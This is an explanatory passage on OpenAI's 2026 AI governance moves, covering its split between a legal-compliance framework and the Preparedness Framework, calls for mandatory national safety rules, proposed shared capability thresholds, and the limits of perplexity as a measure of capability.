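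In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance and kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document that covers practices beyond what the law requires. If California enforces only the Frontier Governance Framework, the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt work on a Critical model may have no legal force, although regulators could perhaps act if OpenAI made false statements about it.

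In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This partly addresses the complaint about self-regulation, although a company that helps write the rules can still influence where the thresholds are set.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further at the end of November, proposing thresholds that all developers would share. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed the next threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Common thresholds would make models comparable and reduce the disadvantage of being careful. The proposal mainly aims to keep very capable systems under human control, but it also calls for standards that limit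 misuse. It leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity alone is a poor guide to misuse, because a developer could train a model to be much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore combine it with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published so far come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.
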